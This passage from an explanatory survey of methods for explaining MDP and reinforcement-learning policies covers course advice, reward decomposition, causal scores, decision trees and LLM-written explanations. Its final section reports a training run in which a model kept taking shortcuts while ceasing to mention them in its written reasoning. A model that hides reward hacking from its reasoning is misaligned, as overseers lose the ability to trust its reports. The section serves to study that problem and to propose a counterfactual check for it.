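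Topin and Veloso were still running a user study when they published. McCalmon and colleagues later included the graphs in their own study and recruited 120 people online. The task was Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill and has to rock back and forth to gain speed. Participants saw a picture of the car and a graph, and had to say which node matched the picture. They were then told the right node and asked what the car would do next.

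| | Chose the right node | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | – | 3% |
| Abstracted Policy Graph | 3% | 28% |
| CAPS | 78% | 87% |

People without a graph almost always got the action wrong, probably because driving towards the goal seems obvious. Those with an Abstracted Policy Graph did better, but they were right only 28 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing among the car's three possible actions.

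The comparison is slightly unfair to Topin and Veloso, because their program can list the features that define each group, but the graphs in the study had no descriptions in words. Still, the gap is so large that wording must account for much of it. CAPS labelled its nodes with phrases such as "high up on the left slope" and "moving right quickly", built from ten predicates that people had written for this one task.

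## What the six systems have in common and where they differ

Like CAPS, all six early systems relied on words that people had written for the task, even if these were only variable names. They differed much more in what they took from the model and in how thoroughly anyone tested the explanations.

| System | Question answered | Taken from the model | What the user reads | Supplied by hand | Size | Tested by |
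|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | Which variable matters most now? | Change in value when one variable changes | Action, short reason and diagram | Frames, templates, diagram | 4 variables | 10 potential users (expert's explanations only) |
| Waterloo courses | Why is this pair of courses best? | Frequency of each reward | One or two sentences with frequencies | Readable names | 117.4 million states | 37 students |
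| Handwashing | Why is this prompt best? | Frequency of each reward | Two to six sentences with frequencies | Readable names | 207,360 states | Nobody |
| Kentucky courses | Why should I take this course? | Value of each possible next course | A paragraph without numbers, including past students' results | Phrases, ranking of grades, past records | About 2,400 states | 195 students, 10 advisers |
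| Reconnaissance robot | What did the robot sense, and how sure is it? | Belief or sensor readings | Verdict with a percentage or readings | A sentence for each action and reading | 8 buildings per mission | 202 people, later 61 |
| Robot controllers | When does the robot do this? | Recorded states and actions | A sentence listing conditions | Predicates and phrases | Three demonstration controllers | Nobody at first |

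The handwashing explanations came from the same program as the Waterloo ones, so the table contains six systems but only five methods. In all six, the planner or controller chose the action before the explanation program started. Users could follow or ignore the advice, but they could not change the model by replying.

### What the explanations point to

The power plant explanations refer to a variable in the present state. Those for Waterloo students and for carers refer to future outcomes, while the Kentucky paragraph refers to the next decision and to past students. The reconnaissance robot reports its belief or the readings it is based on. Hayes and Shah's answers give the conditions under which a robot acts.

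In the two-course example, a student who has passed nothing and has two terms left should start with Basics. If the designer accidentally swaps the two probabilities for Advanced, the best policy starts with Advanced instead. The table shows the main reason each of three methods would give in both cases.

| Method | Correct model: take Basics | Swapped probabilities: take Advanced |
|---|---|---|
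| Power plant | You have two terms left. | You have two terms left. |
| Waterloo | Basics is the only course likely to lead to a pass in Advanced about 0.72 times. | Advanced is the only course likely to lead to a pass in Advanced about 0.96 times. |
| Kentucky | Basics will best prepare you for Advanced. | Advanced will best prepare you for Basics and Advanced. |

The power plant method gives the same reason for opposite advice in the two models. In both, the number of terms left has the largest effect on the value, because a student with no terms left can earn nothing. Nobody could find the designer's error from that reason. The Waterloo sentence contains a forecast, which anyone with past results could check. The Kentucky sentence is odd enough to raise suspicion even without past results.

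Hayes and Shah's kind of answer would also expose the error. With the correct model, students should take Basics whenever they have a term left and have not yet passed it. With the swapped probabilities, they should take it only after passing Advanced. Both rules leave out students who have passed both courses, for whom the choice makes no difference. The rule from the correct model is also the only explanation here from which a student who fails Basics can learn to retake it, though it gives no reason.

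The example doesn't involve beliefs because students know which courses they have passed. Beliefs would matter if a student had to register for the second term before the Basics result came out. The student could then choose Advanced because there was a 90 per cent chance that they had passed Basics.

### What the tests measured

Among the tests of these six systems, only the power plant and reconnaissance experiments had a control group that got the same advice without explanations. They were also the only tests that recorded what people did rather than what they thought. Both used simulations, so no test involved a decision with real consequences.

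At Waterloo, students compared the program's explanations with those of human advisers. The comparison shows which they preferred, but not what either adds to a recommendation alone. The Kentucky surveys report no comparison between types of explanation. Nobody tested the handwashing explanations on carers. Hayes and Shah gave only demonstrations, although Boggess and her co-workers later tested versions of their method on people.

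The power plant test measured learning, because trainees had to work without the assistant at the end. This is a good test for a training program, since an operator in a real emergency may have to manage alone. It would suit the reconnaissance robot less well, because the robot's teammate gets a new message at every building and only has to use it correctly.

People's ratings of their own understanding may reflect trust more than knowledge. In the 2016 trust calibration study by Wang and colleagues, these ratings correlated at 0.71 with trust in the robot but only 0.18 with mission success. Wang and colleagues were also concerned that people who saw only a percentage felt they understood how the robot made decisions, because the percentage shows nothing about how it does so.

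It is better to measure people's understanding separately from their confidence in it. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) reports an experiment that measured both, after people received explanations of how a mobile robot's planner had balanced competing goals. The explanations improved people's understanding of the trade-offs and their confidence in that understanding. In the 2018 reconnaissance experiment, people who saw how confident the robot was felt they understood it better but were worse at identifying its faults.

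People's stated willingness to use a system depends heavily on how researchers ask about it. Of the 44 computer science students at Kentucky who answered these questions, 84 per cent said they would use the program at home or while talking to an adviser. Far fewer said they would often use its recommendations within the university's existing software, and fewer still said they would use it instead of an adviser. One could cite any of these answers as the share of students who would use the program, but none shows that using it would help.

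Correct reliance is the most informative measure for advice, but it would be very hard to use for advice about courses. Mattei and colleagues report that the Kentucky advisers sometimes gave radically different advice about the same student. A researcher could instead follow students for years and compare their results, but would still have to decide whether success means high grades, early graduation or an interesting job.

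Researchers therefore cannot rank the six systems by their test results. A shared test would help, but *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) found that the field still had no standard measure or procedure, and that researchers relied on their own intuition or improvised methods. The paper compared a wide range of explanation types in a study of 286 people.

Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023), in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study Measuring Diverse Explainability*, measured how people ranked explanations separately from how often they wrongly complied with an agent. The type of explanation significantly affected both. A study that collects only preferences, as the course-advice studies mostly did, would miss the effect on compliance.

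### A poor explanation or an incomplete model

In both course-advice projects, people who doubted the advice often objected to what the model left out. Waterloo students mentioned their interests and career plans, and Kentucky students mentioned professors and workload. Mattei and colleagues asked students to rank what mattered to them when choosing a course. In 200 responses, whether the course was required for their major came first, followed by the time of day, interest in the subject and the professor. The grade they expected came fifth, although the Kentucky model rewarded only grades. Mattei and colleagues say that the model covered course requirements implicitly.

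Explaining the model's reasoning cannot resolve these objections. The model treats two students with the same grades as being in the same state, even if one wants to design games and the other wants to teach. The policy therefore recommends the same course to both, and a faithful explanation gives both the same reasons. Khan and colleagues write that no explanation could have convinced the students who still disagreed, because most of them wanted a more elaborate model.

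Other complaints at Waterloo were about the explanation itself, such as the missing frequencies for other courses, which the later version largely supplied. A few students asked how many past records the probabilities were based on. That information is evidence for the model and is not part of the MDP. One way to tell a poor explanation from an incomplete model is to ask whether the user would still object after reading and understanding the whole model.

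Suppose a student in the two-course example can get an internship only by passing Advanced in the first term, and values the internship at 20. Starting with Advanced is then worth 6.6 + 0.3 × 20 = 12.6, compared with 11.16 for starting with Basics. The model does not include the internship, so the program still recommends Basics and still gives the reason that Basics leads to a 0.72 chance of passing Advanced by the end, against 0.30 for starting with Advanced.

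This is a true and complete explanation of why the model recommends Basics. But if the text makes clear that the model counts passes at the end of the second term, the student can see that the advice does not account for their own earlier deadline. The recommendation alone would not have shown them this.

An omission does not always make the advice wrong. If the student valued the internship at 10, starting with Advanced would be worth 9.6, and Basics would still be better. The decision would change only if the internship were worth more than 15.2, about one and a half times the value of a pass in Advanced. Students could use this kind of threshold to judge whether a missing factor matters, but none of the six systems reports one.

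A short explanation can hide the limits of the model. The minimal explanation in this example mentions only Advanced, although the model also rewards a pass in Basics. A student cannot tell whether a factor is missing because the model leaves it out or because it was not needed for the proof. At Waterloo, it would have been enough to add one sentence saying that the program considers only whether the student completes six electives and covers three areas. Khan and colleagues write that showing users what the MDP takes into account is especially important if the MDP does not represent their preferences accurately.

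A standard sentence can also be wrong. Dodson and colleagues mention that their system includes text stating that recommendations depend on a student's past grades and preferences, but the reward function in the version they describe covers only grades. A student who read that text might assume the program had considered their interests.

More recently, *Who Am I Dealing With?* (Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered, 2025) proposes explanations that include the designer's goals, since these may differ from the user's. The paper deals with classical planning rather than MDPs, but the idea would also apply to course advice. A student who reads that the designers wanted people to meet their degree requirements can decide how far they share that aim.

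Khan and colleagues also suggested updating the model automatically if someone still disagrees after reading the explanation, but added that people would first need to understand the existing model. This seems right, because a student who has misread "0.72 times" may disagree just as firmly as one whose interests are missing from the model, and changing the rewards would be the wrong response to a misreading.

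### Generic wording and the language of the subject

The Waterloo templates work for any MDP with readable names. In one explanation from Khan and colleagues, taking CS343 and CS448 is likely to lead to "CoursesCompleted = 6, TermNumber = Final about 0.86 times". An adviser would more likely say that these courses give the student an 86 per cent chance of finishing six electives on time.

The two versions differ only in wording, so a list of phrases is enough to turn one into the other. Kentucky's concept base is such a list, and someone who knows the model can write one fairly quickly. Without it, students using the Kentucky program would read that a course prepares them for "act_SE and act_DM".

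Human advisers also add facts, and so do the Mexican frames and the optional ontology that Khan and colleagues proposed. Facts take more work to supply than phrases, and may have played no part in the choice of action. Translating a variable name carries much less risk, provided the translator knows what the variable means.

The Waterloo students found the advisers' explanations far easier to understand than the program's. But the advisers used both ordinary words and facts about the courses, so the study cannot show how much a list of phrases alone would have helped.

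Khan and colleagues conclude that including subject-specific information makes people more willing to accept explanations but takes designers more effort. They also suggest separating the computed content from its presentation, so that a designer could show the same reasons as a graphic. This would help a carer at the sink, who could probably read two bars on a chart faster than two sentences about frequencies.

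Dodson and colleagues want explanations to use the vocabulary of the subject, partly because they expect people to trust a system more if it uses their own language. This is probably true, but better wording would raise trust in a bad model just as much as in a good one.

Tambwekar and colleagues found that some participants strongly preferred different explanations from the majority, and they argue for adapting explanations to each person. The Mexican assistant had already done this in a simple way by matching the level of detail to the trainee's experience, but it did not check which text each trainee found clearer.

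## Why the methods stayed with small, hand-built models

The early systems explained decisions about a steam drum, university courses, handwashing and a few robots. None of them explained a policy that plays a video game or drives a car from camera images. For the most part, the methods suited only simple agents in simple settings, but this limit had little to do with the number of states. The Waterloo program explained recommendations from a model with 117.4 million states, and it took longer on the much smaller handwashing model.

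In their survey *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022) give three reasons why so few methods explain agents that learn by trial and error. Rewards arrive late, it is hard to tell which earlier actions earned them, and each action changes what the agent sees next, so its data are not independent samples. Course advice also has late rewards that depend on earlier choices, but the Waterloo program could handle them because it had a complete model and could add up every path to a reward.

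### Five conditions

Most of the early methods depended on several of the conditions in this table, and the Waterloo program depended on all five. A neural network that chooses actions from images may meet none of them.

| Condition | What the Waterloo program did with it | A network trained on images |
|---|---|---|
| Known probabilities and rewards | Computed the frequency of each reward | It gives an action, or a score for each action, but no table of probabilities |
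| Variables with readable names | Filled the gaps in its sentences | Its inputs are thousands of pixels, known only by position |
| Few reward terms | Kept explanations short | It often learns from one score that mixes everything together |
| An optimal policy, already computed | Proved that the action beats all others | Its policy may be good, but nobody can prove that an action is best |
| A visible state | Started its forecast from that state | One image may not show speed, or anything out of view |

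Some of these losses are easier to repair than others. If the network learned in a simulator, a programmer can run the network there a thousand times from the present state and count how often it receives each reward. For an event with a true probability of 0.72, the observed frequency would usually be within about 0.03 of that, which is accurate enough for an explanation to a user.

The missing variable names are a harder problem. With images of 84 by 84 pixels, the Mexican group's value rule would compare 7,056 variables and might select the brightness of pixel 3,412 as the most relevant, which would not help any user. A single pixel would probably be the wrong kind of answer anyway, because an object covers many pixels and changing one of them seldom matters.

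Hayes and Shah's method required the fewest of the five conditions and could describe a neural network's behaviour, but a programmer still had to supply a predicate for every fact it mentioned. Later researchers removed the other conditions, usually one or two at a time, but each of their methods lost something in return and still needed names for the facts it mentioned.

### Comparing the policy with another one

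Waterloo students often asked why the program had not recommended the courses they preferred. An answer to such a question is called a *contrastive explanation*. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) designed a method that produces such answers for learning agents and lets the user propose a whole pattern of behaviour as the alternative. In their example, an agent must cross a grid with traps, a forest and a monster. The user asks why it goes up and then right, rather than right until it reaches a wall and then up.

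The program first turns the user's suggestion into a policy. It adds a bonus Q_I to the agent's learned Q-values for the actions the user named:

Q_f(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Applying the agent's usual rule for choosing actions to Q_f gives the user's policy. The bonus shrinks with distance from the current state, so the agent follows the suggestion at first and gradually returns to its own policy.

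The program then simulates both policies. This requires a transition model, which the program can learn from experience if the designer has not provided one. Classifiers translate the simulated states into concepts such as "next to the monster" and label the results as good or bad outcomes. The explanation lists what happens under one policy but not the other.

In the two-course example, a student might ask why they should not start with Advanced. The most likely sequence after starting with Basics is to pass both courses, while the most likely sequence after starting with Advanced is to fail it and then pass Basics. The sequences differ in whether the student passes Advanced, which is the right reason to start with Basics. The program can find this reason without a list of reward terms.

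However, these two sequences have probabilities of only 0.72 and 0.63, and an explanation built from them leaves out everything else that could happen. If a route leads into a trap one time in ten, the most likely sequence would not include the trap. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that a program could model all the possible sequences instead, but that would make the explanation harder to keep short.

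Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for the grid and asked which helped more. People tended to prefer explanations of the whole strategy to explanations of a single action, and more information to less. As the researchers point out, the best next action on such a simple grid was usually obvious, so an explanation of it may have seemed trivial. The survey did not test whether the explanations helped anyone understand the agent better.

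*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* tested understanding more directly. Its robot delivers packages in a building and tries to save time, avoid collisions and stay out of private areas. For each goal, the program searches for another plan that does better on that goal and as well as possible on the others. The explanation states what the robot would gain and lose by switching. For example, another route might be five minutes shorter but add 0.4 expected collisions, and the robot rejects it because the time saved is not worth the extra risk. If no plan does better on a goal, the robot reports that its plan is already the best possible for that goal.

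The program expresses each goal in units that people know, with time in minutes and safety as an expected number of collisions. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so the program counts locations, such as two where the robot is "somewhat intrusive". Users do not have to interpret an arbitrary reward or a discounted count such as the "12.71 times" in the handwashing explanation.

In the experiment, each participant received a set of preferences, stated as a price for each second, collision and degree of intrusion, and judged whether the robot's plan was the best available for those preferences. Everyone saw the plan and its expected results, and about half also saw the explanation. The researchers excluded seven people with invalid answers, leaving 99 who each judged three plans.

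The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times higher with the explanation. The paper's discussion describes this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which overstates it. For a typical participant and question, the published regression implies these chances of a correct judgement:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The plan suits the person's preferences | 68% | 89% |
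| The plan does not suit them | 44% | 75% |

People without explanations therefore did slightly worse than chance when the plan did not suit them. They were no less confident in these cases, so they had no warning that they were likely to be wrong.

This is good evidence that the explanations help people catch a plan that is wrong for them. It is weaker evidence that the participants understood how the robot plans, because the explanation gave them up to three other plans and they could work out the cost of each with a calculator. A user of a real robot would also have to know their own preferences, which people rarely have in the form of exact prices.

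The method also requires more work from the designer than the Waterloo program did. The designer has to specify which features of the building affect each goal, how to measure the effect and what to call it. The program must solve an additional planning problem for every alternative plan it describes. The method is therefore even less suited to an agent that learns from images, but it gives users much better explanations.

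### Separating mixed rewards

The delivery robot could explain its trade-offs because its designers had kept time, collisions and intrusiveness apart. A learning agent often gets a single number at each step, so it has no record of what it gained or lost. In 2019 Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed *reward decomposition* for such agents. The designer divides the reward into types, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type c:

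Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The agent takes the action with the highest total. To explain why it chose action a over action b, the program subtracts the Q-values type by type:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a) − Q_c(s, b)

Suppose the student can get an internship, worth 20 to them, only by passing Advanced in the first term. If the designer adds this reward to the two-course model, Advanced becomes the best first course.

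| Reward type | Advanced first | Basics first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internship | 6.00 | 0 | +6.00 |
| Pass in Advanced | 3.00 | 7.20 | −4.20 |
| Pass in Basics | 3.60 | 3.96 | −0.36 |
| Total | 12.60 | 11.16 | +1.44 |

The Waterloo program would have to include all three terms for the total to exceed 11.16, so it would list all three as reasons for starting with Advanced, even though starting with Basics does better on two of them. With reward decomposition, a minimal sufficient explanation is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. Here the internship is enough on its own, because its advantage of 6.00 is greater than the combined disadvantages of 4.56. The student can also see that starting with Advanced makes passing it by the end much less likely.

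Reward decomposition works with neural networks and needs no transition model, because the agent learns its Q-values from experience. Its explanations are faithful to the agent's choice, since the agent adds up the same Q-values to choose its action. But those values may be inaccurate, and if the agent has overestimated the chance of getting the internship, the explanation will contain the same error. The student would see an advantage of 6.00 but not the 0.3 chance behind it, so they couldn't compare that chance with their own results.

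The designer also has to choose useful types. If the model had one type for all course passes, the student would see a single disadvantage of 4.56 and not know that nearly all of it concerned Advanced.

Bertram and Wei (2018), in *Explainable Deterministic MDPs*, trace a policy back to its rewards without computing the policy first. Their method relies on the shape of the value function, which has a peak at each reward and falls away with distance. If an agent can return to a reward r every φ steps, then at a distance of d steps that reward is worth

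γ^d · r / (1 − γ^φ)

In an invented example with γ = 0.9, a robot in a corridor is three steps from a reward of 10 that it can collect again every two steps. That reward is worth 0.9³ × 10 / (1 − 0.9²), or about 38.4. After one step, the robot passes a reward of 4, which it collects only once because staying to collect it repeatedly would earn less. This adds 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, for a total of 42.0, and about 91 per cent of that total comes from the larger reward.

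These percentages are easy to read. The method can also map which reward the robot will end up at from each starting point. However, the method works only if each action has only one possible result, all rewards are positive and the agent can get from any state to any other. The first requirement rules out every course in the Waterloo and Kentucky models, and the second rules out the penalties in the handwashing model. Bertram and Wei did not test the method on users.

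They believed their work was the first to trace a policy directly to rewards in this way. Nine years earlier, the Waterloo program had divided a policy's value among its rewards in a model where actions had uncertain results, but it had to compute the policy first.

### Causes other than rewards

Nashed and colleagues point out that most earlier methods examined only one part of an MDP, such as the state variables in the Mexican power plant system or the rewards in the Waterloo system. Their framework applies one definition of cause to any part of the model, including the transition probabilities and future states.

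The definition starts from a change that did not happen. A variable X is a cause of an action if changing it would change the action. Sometimes the action changes only if other variables W change too. X still counts as a cause in that case, provided that changing W, or any part of it, would not have been enough without X. The *responsibility* of X is

1 / (1 + number of variables in W)

A variable has a responsibility of 1 if changing it alone can change the action, and ½ if another variable must change too. The group's program, MeanRESP, refines this score by also measuring what share of the possible changes to the variable would change the action.

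In the two-course example, the advice is to start with Basics because the student has not passed it. That is the only fact that would alter the advice if it changed. The Mexican group's value rule had instead picked the number of terms left.

The program tests a transition probability by changing it and computing the policy again. Starting with Basics remains best until the chance of passing Advanced without Basics rises from 0.3 to about 0.69, or the chance of passing it after Basics falls from 0.8 to about 0.29. If the program tried values spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 31 per cent of them would change the advice in the first case and 29 per cent in the second. Both probabilities are therefore causes, with nearly equal scores. The program reports only these scores, but the thresholds would be more useful to a designer, who could see from them that neither estimate needs to be very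 accurate.

Nashed and colleagues give an example in which the causes of an action reveal a badly chosen reward. A robot on a grid can reach several goals and can stop for repairs. When repairs carry a small penalty, two of the goal rewards cause its move to the left. When repairs earn a small reward instead, the robot makes the same move, but only one of those two goal rewards is still a cause. Its policy is now to keep returning for repairs and never reach the other goal. A designer who saw only the move would not notice this change.

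Exact computation soon becomes too slow because the number of combinations of changes the program has to try grows exponentially with the number of variables. A faster version tries a random sample of these combinations. It can miss a cause but never reports a false one. If a cause has a score of 0.3, the chance of missing it after 20 samples is at most 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand.

Because the framework can explain a decision by a range of causes, someone has to choose which ones a user should see. In one of the group's studies, about 200 people watched clips of a simulated self-driving car and rated a single explanation after each clip. Half were told to imagine being passengers with no control, and the other half were told to imagine being drivers who could take over. The two groups' ratings differed significantly for only one of the four kinds of explanation, the kind about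 future states. People also sometimes felt that an explanation improved their understanding without finding it necessary.

Most of this range is unavailable for a neural network. Nashed and colleagues write that their program cannot usefully test the effect of other rewards or probabilities, because the network contains no model of the world that a person could read. The program can still change the inputs and check whether the action changes. This works well if the inputs are facts such as the distance to the next car, but if they are pixels, the program can again only identify a spot in an image.

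### Imperfect policies and hidden states

The Waterloo proof works only for an action that is better than every other. For large problems, people often have to settle for a policy that is only good enough, and a user may need to understand that policy too. *TLdR* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2020) summarises a policy whether or not it is optimal. The program looks for *landmarks*, which are facts that must become true at some point however the policy's actions turn out.

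Their example is a phone assistant that plans a trip to an airport. The full policy has branches for delays and missed connections. The summary lists the places the traveller will pass through in every case: a certain station, the shuttle stop, the airport, the gate and the plane. The traveller can ask about any of these, such as what would happen if they avoided the shuttle.

To find the landmarks, the program turns the policy into a simpler planning problem without chance. Each state that the policy can reach becomes one action, which requires the facts of that state and adds every new fact that could follow. Existing planning software then finds the facts that every successful plan needs.

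A list of landmarks leaves out everything that depends on chance, which is often what a user wants to know about. It also requires a policy certain to reach its goal eventually. A student with two terms left has no such policy, because they may fail both courses. The program still needs a known model and named facts.

The requirement that the state be visible has been harder to drop. The reconnaissance robot reported its belief as a percentage, but a belief over thousands of states would be too long to report. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) instead uses policies with limited memory. Such a policy has a few memory settings, each with one table that gives an action for every observation and another that shows when to switch settings.

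In one example, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze and can see only the walls around it, so several places look the same. It starts with a setting that makes it go up in a certain kind of corridor. Once it has seen one of two other kinds of place, it switches to a second setting that makes it go down in that kind of corridor. Explaining this choice requires knowing what the mouse saw earlier, because the corridor looks the same in both cases.

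The tables can be very long, so Azeem and colleagues convert each one into a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. Each tree grows until it matches its table exactly, so the agent behaves as before. On one set of test problems, the trees for switching between settings were on average 13.5 times smaller than the tables, and the trees for choosing actions were 1.7 times smaller. Computing all the policies for these problems took 94 minutes, and converting them took less than six.

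Most people would still not accept a small tree as an explanation. One policy controlled a rover that had to cross a grid without running out of fuel. The trees could be read as rules for when to go south, east, north or west, but Azeem and colleagues had to work out for themselves that the rover was going in circles until it could refuel safely. They describe this as manual work and present the trees as a first step. They judged how easy a tree is to understand by its size and did not test the trees on users.

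The trees show what the agent does and when, but not why those actions are good. To explain that, a program would still need the rewards and the probabilities, as the Waterloo program did.

### Copying a policy and describing the copy

Azeem and colleagues started from a policy that another program had written out in full as a table. Nobody has such a table for a neural network. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) train a decision tree to imitate the agent using only records of its states and actions, which they call *distillation*. To explain an action, their program follows the tree from its first question to that action and gives this path to a language model, along with a description of the task. The language model writes the explanation in ordinary English.

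The main test was a search-and-rescue game in which one agent clears rubble and another treats victims. Some agents cleared rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first. The researchers looked at moments when both strategies would lead to the same move, and checked GPT-4's explanations by hand. For the agents that explored first, the explanations identified the right strategy in 18 of 20 cases when GPT-4 was given the path through the tree. When it was given a list of the agent's past moves instead, or no record at all, the explanations were never right, because they were based on the assumption that an agent in a rescue game must be trying to rescue someone.

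When a language model explains an agent's behavior from general knowledge, there is a serious risk that the explanation will be sensible and well written but describe what most agents would be doing rather than what this one is doing. The Mexican group's frames had a similar weakness, but an expert had written those explanations in advance.

The path has its own weakness because it covers only the present decision. When a rubble-first agent was about to clear rubble or finish another immediate task, GPT-4 correctly predicted its next move from the explanation in only 40 per cent of cases. The figure was 65 per cent when the explanation was written without any record of the agent's behaviour.

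Zhang and colleagues also asked 29 people to predict an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times higher with the tree-based explanations than with none, and about 14 times higher than with explanations that the language model had written from a list of past moves. These figures suggest that people predicted less accurately with the explanations from past moves than with no explanation.

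Yet people did not significantly prefer the tree-based explanations to those based on past moves. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but accepted it because it might be true of some other agent. Participants also could not reliably identify false statements. A developer who chose between the two methods by user preference could easily pick the harmful one.

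People did much worse with a plain printout of the path than with the language model's version, even though both contained the same rules. This is some evidence against judging a tree by its size alone, as Azeem and colleagues did.

Zhang and colleagues give up the guarantee that an explanation describes the policy itself. Suppose a tree is trained on records of students who followed the advice in the two-course example, and everyone in the records happened to pass Basics. The rules "take Advanced if you have passed Basics" and "take Advanced if you have one term left" would both fit every record. A tree that used the second rule would predict every recorded decision correctly, but its explanation would be wrong. It would also predict the wrong decision for a student who failed Basics.

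Zhang and colleagues accept that there is no such guarantee, but argue that an explanation only needs to be faithful enough for its purpose. People predict pets and other people quite well with rough mental models. This argument is reasonable for someone who works beside a robot and wants to know where it will go next, but weak for a designer looking for an error, because the error may be in the states where the tree and the policy differ.

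The method could in principle explain any agent, but it was tested only on agents that followed rules the researchers had written. This let the researchers check the explanations against the agents' real aims. A decision tree also needs inputs such as "room 3 is unexplored", so the method does not work directly on images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that another program could first extract such facts from the images. That program would add another approximation, because the facts it extracts might differ from what the policy responds to.

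### Accounts that agents write themselves

Many current agents are themselves language models and can write out their reasons as they work. These explanations don't require any of the five conditions. The agent can mention a student's career plans or a wet floor without having a variable for either, and the user can ask follow-up questions.

But the way an agent produces such an account does not tie it to the cause of the action. The Waterloo method computes its reasons from the frequencies and rewards that make the action the best one, so if the designer changes a reward, both the action and the reasons are computed from the new figure. Training can change what a language model writes about its actions without changing the actions in the same way.

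*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved much more than it had. Google cites the case as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

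A written account can still be accurate, and Nashed and colleagues' definition of a cause suggests one way to check it. Suppose an agent recommends Basics and writes that the student needs it because they have not passed it yet. A tester can give the agent the same case, except that the student has already passed Basics. If the agent still recommends it, the reason it gave did not determine its recommendation.
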